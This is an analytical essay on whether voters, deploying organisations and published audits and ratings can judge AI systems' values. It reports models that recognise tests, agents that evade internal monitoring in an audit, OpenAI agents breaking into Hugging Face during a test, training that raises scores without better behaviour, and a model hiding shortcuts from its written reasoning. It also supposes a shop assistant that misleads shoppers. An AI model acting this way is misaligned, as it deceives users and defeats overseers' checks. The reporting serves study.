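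A vote against a data center also tells developers little about how people want AI systems to behave. People worried about electricity bills, water and the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, some called the buildings "soulless", and others wondered whether they would expand surveillance. A developer that loses such a vote learns to build elsewhere, but not whether its model should flatter users less. Residents of a town that blocks a data center can also still use the model, because it can run on servers in another state.

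### What the AI money bought

Companies and investors with a stake in AI rules also tried to influence the election, mainly through super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Most of the money came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred a nonprofit associated with Public First from using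 the company's donations on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th District and had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. According to Stan, whose total is slightly higher than Sledge's, Public First spent about $15 million to support Bores and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him.

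Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that voters punished Bores for regulating AI. A voter who wanted strict rules could have picked either candidate. The network that favoured light regulation defeated Bores but did not send a supporter of light regulation to Congress, and the side with more money lost.

After that, the AI groups mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The main candidate Leading the Future backed in a competitive race was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan puts its spending on her at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million, including her primary runoff. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie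 Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

The messages were sometimes about AI and sometimes about who would control it. In Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future supported the Republican senator Roger Marshall with an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". Republican voters could respond based on their opposition to those politicians, without knowing anything about the rules for AI. Marshall lost, but AI groups had spent only $81,000 on the race, so his defeat is a poor test of the message.

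Most of the results that supporters of either network could cite are weak evidence for their case. Political groups can raise their win rate by backing candidates who are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that advertised 86 winners in 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election.

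A candidate's loss also may not show that voters rejected the candidate's position on AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI groups struggled to turn spending into victories. But Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including candidates Public First had supported. If voters had been punishing opponents of regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. A bad year for Republicans is a simpler explanation for both sets of defeats. White lists Gabe Evans's loss of his Colorado seat as a success for Public First, which had opposed him, but Evans was also a Republican running in a Democratic year.

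The polls and the results therefore don't show how many votes AI changed. To find out, researchers would need something like Brazil's lottery, such as an advertising campaign about AI policy run in randomly chosen districts. They could then compare the votes there with the votes in similar districts where the campaign didn't run.

### What politicians did before anyone voted

Voters can influence officials without changing an election result if the officials expect to lose votes and act before the vote. In the webinar Mills describes, Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, said that Greg Abbott (the Texas Republican, who lost) and Josh Shapiro (the Pennsylvania Democrat, who won) had grown more skeptical of data centers as the election for governor approached. Mamo thought they were responding to public resistance, though he hadn't seen their private polling. According to PBS News'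 *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned on hard-line stances on data centers.

The governors may have learned that data centers raise their constituents' electricity bills, in which case accountability is working as it should. Or they may have been pandering, opposing projects they privately thought worthwhile. Their public statements would sound the same in both cases.

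This problem is especially serious for rules about how AI systems behave, because voters are unlikely to learn before the next election whether a rule worked. Suppose a law requires developers to test their models before release, and this cuts the yearly risk of a serious accident from 10 to 5 per cent. Over a two-year term, the chance of no accident rises from 81 to about 90 per cent. Voters would probably see two years without an accident whether or not the law passed, and if an accident did happen, they might blame the official who had passed it. An official who wants credit by the next election would do better to block a data center, because voters can see that it wasn't built.

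## Can the organisations that deploy AI judge its values?

Organisations that deploy AI have more direct power over suppliers than voters do, and they can learn more about a system than a single customer can. A company with a support chatbot can keep every conversation. It can test several models on its own cases before choosing one, write conditions into the contract, and switch to another supplier if the first breaks them.

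A deploying organisation's complaints are also much more likely than an individual user's to get the product changed. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to adapt the model to the agency's work.

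Rare misconduct is harder to notice than a refusal. Suppose a company's chatbot has a million conversations a year and seriously misleads a customer in one of every 100,000, or ten in all. If staff read 2,000 transcripts chosen at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten. An automated reviewer could read every transcript. If it caught all ten but also flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations, staff would have about 10,000 transcripts to check. At two minutes each, that is about eight weeks' work for one person. A company can afford this work, but a customer cannot do it without access to the transcripts.

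The company may also know facts that the customer doesn't, such as whether she was entitled to a refund, so it can catch some lies that she would have believed. But its records cover only situations that have already arisen. Tests can cover others, though the UK AI Security Institute found that newer models often recognize that someone may be testing them. The supplier will also replace the model before long, and the new version may behave differently.

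Even one of the world's largest buyers could not overcome these limits. During the US Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that using Claude would mean operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Yet the department and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before using it, comparing its answers with those of people and other models. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, noted that the government had not explained why these tests would miss hidden biases. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque model, which left the question of whether it trusted Anthropic. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer suggests that trust was the main issue.

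### Paying for what the firm can count

Employers have long had to manage people whose work they can only partly observe. They often pay fixed wages instead of bonuses, even when they have good measures of output and staff would respond strongly to bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explained that this is because most jobs contain several tasks. If a firm pays a bonus for one task and can't measure another, employees lose potential bonus pay for every hour they spend on the second.

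Suppose a support agent works eight hours a day. An honest answer takes her 12 minutes, because she has to look up the account and mention any refund due to the customer. A bluff takes six. The firm values each closed ticket at $5. Each bluff later costs the firm $4 in lost business, but it never connects the loss with the ticket. The agent dislikes bluffing and would give up 50 cents a ticket to avoid it. All three pay schemes below give her $160 for a day of honest answers.

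| Daily pay | What she does | Profit the firm sees | Profit after lost business |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160 | Closes 40 tickets honestly | $40 | $40 |
| $140 plus 50 cents a ticket | Closes 40 tickets honestly | $40 | $40 |
| $80 plus $2 a ticket | Closes 80 tickets by bluffing | $160 | −$160 |

Under the last scheme, bluffing earns her an extra $80 a day, which is more than the $40 she would give up to avoid it. The firm's profit quadruples, so it has good reason to extend the scheme to other staff. She stays honest only while the bonus is below $1 a ticket.

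When two tasks are equally tiring, an employee will willingly divide her time between them only if an extra hour of either earns her the same amount. A firm that can't pay for honesty can equalize the two rewards only by paying a fixed wage, with no bonus for speed. This works if she will put in a reasonable day without a bonus. The firm can also separate the jobs, so that the person who decides on refunds is not the one paid to close tickets.

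An AI developer has a limited number of researchers and computers. If buyers compare models by benchmark scores and price, a month spent raising a model's scores can win contracts that a month spent making it more honest with the buyers' customers probably would not. The developer is then in the same position as the agent paid $2 a ticket. The equivalent of a fixed wage would be a long contract that the buyer does not reopen whenever a rival scores two points higher. Such a contract would give the developer time for work that nobody measures, but it would also protect a developer that neglects that work.

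The problem is smaller when improving a model's performance also improves its values. A model that learns to check an account before answering may become both more accurate and more honest, so a buyer who rewards accuracy also gets some honesty. Rewarding high scores conflicts with honesty when a false answer scores at least as well as a true one.

Some AI companies already charge for each customer-service request they resolve. In 2025, Intercom charged businesses 99 cents per conversation resolved by its AI agent, Fin. It counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help. Intercom therefore charged the same price whether a customer got a true answer, believed a false one or gave up. Its clients can read the transcripts and stop using Fin if they dislike what they find, which gives Intercom some reason to care about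 the difference.

### What firms weigh, and what it costs them to switch

Good evidence on how businesses choose models is scarce, and it mostly concerns performance and price. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which developers keep on their own or their partners' servers, accounted for about 80 per cent of use. Closed models cost about six times as much on average as open models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open models usually matched the performance of closed models within months.

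Buyers were therefore not just looking for the highest score per dollar. Some may have paid more because they trusted a particular developer, perhaps partly for its values. They may also have wanted better security or technical support, or may never have compared the alternatives. Purchase data can't distinguish between these explanations.

In 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 150 technical leaders. Only 11 per cent had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so its ranking of the suppliers deserves some suspicion, but it had less reason to distort these figures. They suggest that a typical business changes its model without changing its developer. A company that tested the old model for honesty would have to test the new one too, and it is unlikely to do so if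 it sees the change as a routine upgrade.

In its April 2025 guidance on buying AI, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to protect themselves against dependence on one vendor, for instance with contract terms that let them take their data and models elsewhere.

The ban on Anthropic the following February showed how much the difficulty of switching varies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But the Defense Department gave its own units 180 days to comply. Trade associations told the court that some of their members had built Claude or its work into products they sold to the government, and would have to re-engineer those products.

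None of this evidence shows how much switching costs, and a sudden ban probably costs more than a planned move. But replacing a chatbot that employees use in a browser is evidently much easier than replacing a model built into other software. Deployers that have built a model into their software tend to have the longest records of how it behaves, so those that know most about a supplier may also find it hardest to leave.

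### A buyer's definition of neutrality

A deployer that judges a system's values will judge them by its own. The US government did this openly in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

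The order gives practical reasons. It says one model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. A government that relies on AI for information has good reason to avoid a system that alters facts to suit its developer's politics, whatever those politics.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as neutral. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is "DEI", or diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration opposes. A different administration could keep the same two principles and replace the example, so developers that want federal contracts have a reason to follow the views of whoever is in office.

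The order also requires a vendor to pay for removing its system if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the principles and did not fix the problem. This lowers the agency's cost of switching, which makes its threat to leave more believable.

Enforcement still depends on what agencies can observe. Under the budget office's December 2025 guidance, they collect vendor documents such as the acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's characteristics. The guidance also calls for a way for users to report biased answers. The order discourages agencies from demanding a model's weights. Documents and complaints should reveal an obvious bias, such as a model that changes the race or sex of popes in images. They would probably miss a slight bias like the one Finke and Casper found in how OpenAI's models discussed OpenAI, which took thousands of answers to measure. An agency could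 afford such a test, and the order doesn't prevent it from running one.

### The Pentagon against its supplier

The government's dispute with Anthropic was about limits that anyone could read in a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

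In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract to buy AI. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February.

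Anthropic had a separate reason for each limit. It argued that legislators had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. It also believed Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company said it left military decisions to the department, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

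The government's main reason was that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Hegseth said other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and the California court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to that use.

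The government also worried, by Lawfare's account of its case, that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products to enforce the company's own morality. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or alter a model once the department had installed it, so the government came to focus on future versions. A contract could not fully settle this fear, because a company willing to alter a model secretly could also falsely promise not to.

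The government went much further than switching suppliers. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth then designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. That was at least ten times the value of its agreement with the department, which had been worth at most $200 million over two years. The potential loss was so large because the government was also driving away Anthropic's other customers, and the users who deleted ChatGPT that weekend had no comparable power over OpenAI.

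The courts have reached different conclusions about the two designations. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set one aside and ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Judge Lin pointed to conduct inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but stressed that the department could choose any AI vendor.

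On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The law in this case, passed in 2018, is broader than the one in California, and the majority held that it covers a supplier with good intentions. By Bot Mutiny's account, the court held that the company's conduct mattered under this law and its motives did not. Anthropic denied being able to switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the department would need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one through training.

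The difference between the laws explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech. The appeals court found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

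On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department is allowed to keep Claude out of its supply chain, and Lin's order still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors on work outside that supply chain.

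The dispute shows clearly that a deployer can penalize values it rejects. The government cared about the limits, could read them, had other suppliers and was willing to bear the cost of switching. It acted within weeks. It could do this because the values were in the contract. It knew much less about the values Anthropic had trained into the model, and its fears about those still depended on how far it trusted the company.

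Suppliers could draw the wrong lesson from that difference. Anthropic stated its limits openly and was penalised for it. A company that trained the same reluctance into its model and signed the "all lawful uses" clause would have had nothing to refuse in February, though it would have risked serious consequences if the department later found out. Henderson warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and risking the same label. If suppliers respond by disclosing less, deployers will find it harder to judge the next model.

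### When the deployer gains from misleading the user

The surveillance limit would have protected Americans who had no part in the purchase. People who talk to a company's AI system often had no part in choosing it either. This does no harm when they and the company want the same thing. A law firm that buys a research assistant for its own lawyers wants accurate citations as much as they do, since the firm bears the consequences of mistakes. A shop that buys an assistant to sell products to its customers may not share their interests so closely.

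Suppose a shop makes $15 on a basic vacuum cleaner and $40 on an expensive one. An honest assistant recommends the basic model to a shopper who needs nothing more. A persuasive assistant talks her into the expensive one, and the shop makes an extra $25. If she realizes what happened and never comes back, the shop loses $50 of future profit. The persuasive assistant therefore earns the shop more unless at least half of these shoppers find out and leave.

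In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, fewer than one in four of the people whom a chatbot had steered reported any bias, and not all of them would have stopped using the shop. If a quarter did leave, the shop would lose an average of $12.50 of the extra $25 it made on each misled shopper and keep the other $12.50. If it also had to refund the $25 to everyone who noticed, it would still keep an average of $6.25. Honesty becomes more profitable only when each discovery costs the shop more than $100.

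Courts can add to that cost. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer. But the passenger could show that the answer was false because he had a screenshot and a refused claim, whereas a shopper whose vacuum cleaner works well has no such evidence.

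The shop, by contrast, could find out, because it has the transcripts and sales figures and could test each model on shoppers whose needs it already knows. It could also learn from the same tests which model sells the most expensive vacuum cleaners. If it looked only at its own profit, it would choose that model, even though its customers had most reason to avoid it.

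## Can published tests, ratings and audits make values visible?

A shopper can't test a shop's assistant on a hundred customers whose needs she already knows, but someone else could run that test and publish the results. Even an imperfect rating would help her. In the earlier model of five suppliers, choosers whose observations of values were very noisy, and who discounted them accordingly, got a winner whose values were only 0.11 standard deviations better than average. If a rating reduced the noise to the size of the real differences between suppliers, that figure would rise to 0.47.

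Suppliers with good values would gain from such a rating, so they have a reason to provide the evidence themselves. In 1981, two economists showed that such voluntary disclosure could, in theory, reveal the truth about every supplier, including those with bad values.

### Why silence should give a bad supplier away

Suppose three companies sell AI advisers. If buyers knew how loyal each adviser was, they would pay $40 a month for the first, $22 for the second and $10 for the third. If they can't tell the advisers apart, they will pay the average, $24, for any of them. The first company can prove its adviser's loyalty at no cost, so it does, and charges $40. Buyers then know that the other two are worth less, and will pay only $16, their average, for either. The second company can get more than that by proving that its adviser is worth $22. Buyers can then work out that the third adviser is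 worth $10 without seeing any evidence about it.

Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the argument holds even for a monopolist, which has no honest rival to expose it. In his example, a seller labels each box of apples with the minimum number it contains. If the label promises at least six, a buyer can infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best by stating the true number. Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misstate them.

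This argument relies on assumptions that don't fit AI advisers well. If they did, nobody would need to force developers to disclose anything, and a customer could assume that any missing evidence was unfavorable to the developer.

Grossman limits it to claims that a third party can easily check after the sale, such as the number of apples in a box. A promise that the product will make the buyer happy doesn't qualify, and a promise that an adviser puts its client first is hardly easier to check. For qualities that nobody can verify, Grossman suggests a warranty against some visible event that happens more often with bad products. A carmaker can't easily prove that it built a car well, but it can promise to pay for breakdowns. An AI developer could likewise promise to compensate customers whose agent deletes their files. Such a warranty wouldn't help the client of the steering adviser, because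 she never sees anything break down.

Milgrom's result also requires buyers to notice when a seller is withholding information. They would notice if a seller didn't say how many apples were in a box, but customers don't know which tests a developer ran. Suppose it runs ten equally noisy tests of a model's honesty and publishes only the best result. On average, that result will overstate the model's honesty by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise, even though the developer has published nothing false.

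Proof also costs money. If an audit cost the equivalent of $8 a month per customer, the second company would keep only $14, so it would do better to stay silent and collect the same $16 as the worst company.

Finally, buyers have to draw the right conclusion when a company discloses nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold information that mattered to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players were not skeptical enough about withheld information, and those who withheld it judged this fairly accurately. If buyers of AI advisers ignored silence, they would keep paying $24 for any undocumented adviser, and the second company would disclose nothing, like the third. Buyers would also be slow to correct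 this mistake, because they get little feedback about a credence quality.

The theory also assumes that buyers agree on which supplier is best, but buyers disagree about values. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons attracted some customers and lost it the Pentagon's business. A developer that hopes to sell to both kinds of buyer may prefer to stay vague about its values.

### Grades in restaurant windows

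Governments can require disclosure when it does not happen voluntarily. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without making them display the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. Two months later, inspectors began issuing letter-grade cards for restaurants to put in their windows.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' hygiene scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, earning an A rather than a B raised revenue by about 5 per cent. Inspectors might have started marking more generously, so they also looked at hospital records, and estimated that the cards reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20 per cent.

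Some cities in the county took months to make the cards compulsory, and until then restaurants could choose whether to display them. The cards had almost as much effect on hygiene scores in those cities as where they were compulsory, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict for a claim that anyone can verify. But Jin and Leslie point out that owners may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

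The hospital result, which officials and commentators cited when other places debated whether to grade restaurants, has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its cards. Illness then fell across the region. The original method detected equally large apparent effects in southern counties that had not changed their grading.

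In a reply to Ho and colleagues, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that illness fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but accept that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so the cards probably did change how restaurants scored and where people ate, but it is uncertain whether they made the food safer. A rating of AI systems could also raise scores and redirect customers without improving what it is supposed to measure, and there is no equivalent of hospital records for tracking bad advice.

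### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Los Angeles restaurants did not choose their inspectors, but firms in many industries choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor every year. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates,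 a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

The researchers and the state regulator randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system with four changes:

- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

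Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new system cut such reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of the regulator closing them or cutting off their water and electricity. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in 2015.

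Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. But because the researchers made all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose and pay their auditors. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much.

Repeat measurements would be harder to arrange for AI than for a chimney, which two engineers can sample with the same instruments. Two auditors of a model's loyalty might reasonably invent different scenarios and disagree about which answers were disloyal, so a difference between their reports would not prove that either had cheated.

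### Cars that passed only in the laboratory

An honest auditor with good instruments can still get the wrong answer if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that fully turned on the emissions controls only during official tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides allowed by US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) standards, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

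Regulators quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* said Volkswagen's software recognized emissions tests by the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, all of which closely matched the official procedure. American regulators discovered the software in 2015 after an independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA then added screening for such software to its checks. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion in civil claims.

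A fixed procedure lets regulators compare one car with another, but it gives a manufacturer something to detect. AI tests involve the same trade-off. If every developer uses one well-known test, buyers can compare the results, but the test may turn up in a model's training data or have features that a model can learn to recognize. Someone at Volkswagen had to write the software that detected emissions tests, but a language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, so an investigator might not find a responsible engineer or any suspicious code.

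### What developers say about their own models

Some AI developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic uses its constitution to train its Claude models, and in January 2026 it published a new version that explains the reasons for the behavior it wants. These documents give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. Without one, a developer could describe almost any behavior as intended. If a developer has promised in writing that its model won't flatter people, a user can use a transcript full of flattery to show that something has gone wrong. But the documents don't measure how models behave, and the companies that write them also pay for them.

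Developers also publish system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe how it did on the developer's tests. The developer pays for most of these tests, chooses them and decides how to report the results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies tested their leading models extensively but often gave outsiders too little detail to reproduce the results. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before its release. None adequately disclosed how far the model's training data overlapped with the tests, so a reader can't tell how much of a good score came from training on similar questions.

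### Two indexes and what they grade

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Researchers from universities including Stanford, Princeton and MIT run the index, and its website names no funder. The 13 companies in the latest edition, from December 2025, scored an average of 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had made some indicators harder to satisfy, which probably explains part of the fall, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

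These results don't look like what Grossman and Milgrom predicted. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. They don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics companies are most secretive about, including training data and the effects of models after release. But companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more, which fits the earlier evidence that a large deployer can demand answers that an individual customer can't.

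The index measures openness, so a company could earn full marks for a model with bad values if it described the model openly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to judging conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that relies on donations, campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. It gathers evidence on nine companies, and seven outside experts grade them on 37 indicators in six areas.

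In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the highest grade for sharing information was a B+, while the highest for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing AI from causing a global catastrophe, was a D+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. By recording this, the index gave companies slightly more reason to keep their promises, since customers rarely compare a company's current policy with the one it published two years earlier.

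But the index grades companies' practices, not how their models behave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores don't certify that a model will perform safely in use. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests. The grade may still have been fair, because a company can assess risks better than its rivals and still miss a serious one. But it would have misled a customer who took it as a prediction of how OpenAI's agents would behave.

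Other organizations compare the models themselves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. In the transparency index, however, developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than other companies. The two projects may not cover the same developers, but their results suggest that a buyer should not judge a model's conduct by its developer's openness.

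### Outsiders with access

An outside auditor can examine things that an index based on public documents would not reveal. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes one such audit. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and found that OpenAI had not been monitoring the training runs in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

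The audit improved a safeguard that customers could not have known was weak, but it measured OpenAI's ability to catch misconduct, not the amount of misconduct. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one of the pressures on the auditors in Gujarat. METR still needs a company's permission to examine internal systems, and a company that disliked the findings could refuse the next request. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, but it may also depend on developers for early access to models.

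Governments can get access more easily than nonprofits can, but they don't always share what they learn. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, an AI safety newsletter, that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but chose not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026). Secrecy can be sensible when a test shows how to carry out a cyberattack. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider trend of companies disclosing information privately, under both voluntary commitments and recent laws. Customers can't use private disclosures to choose between models already on sale, though the disclosures may help officials stop a dangerous release.

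### Better scores without better values

A developer that knows how others will judge its model can train the model for the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic show that the meaning of a good score depends on how the model was trained. They tested older Claude models by putting them in fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on similar cases improved its results on that test but not on separate audits of its behavior.

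Other kinds of training carried over to very different situations. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehavior fell to about zero on a test that tempted the model itself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well also reduced misbehavior.

Two developers could publish the same excellent score, one because its model behaves better in general and the other because its model was trained for the test. A buyer could tell them apart by looking at audits that neither developer had trained for, or by finding out what was in the training data, but Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses this.

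Training can also hide the evidence a test relies on. Many evaluators read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, looking for signs that it plans to cheat. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

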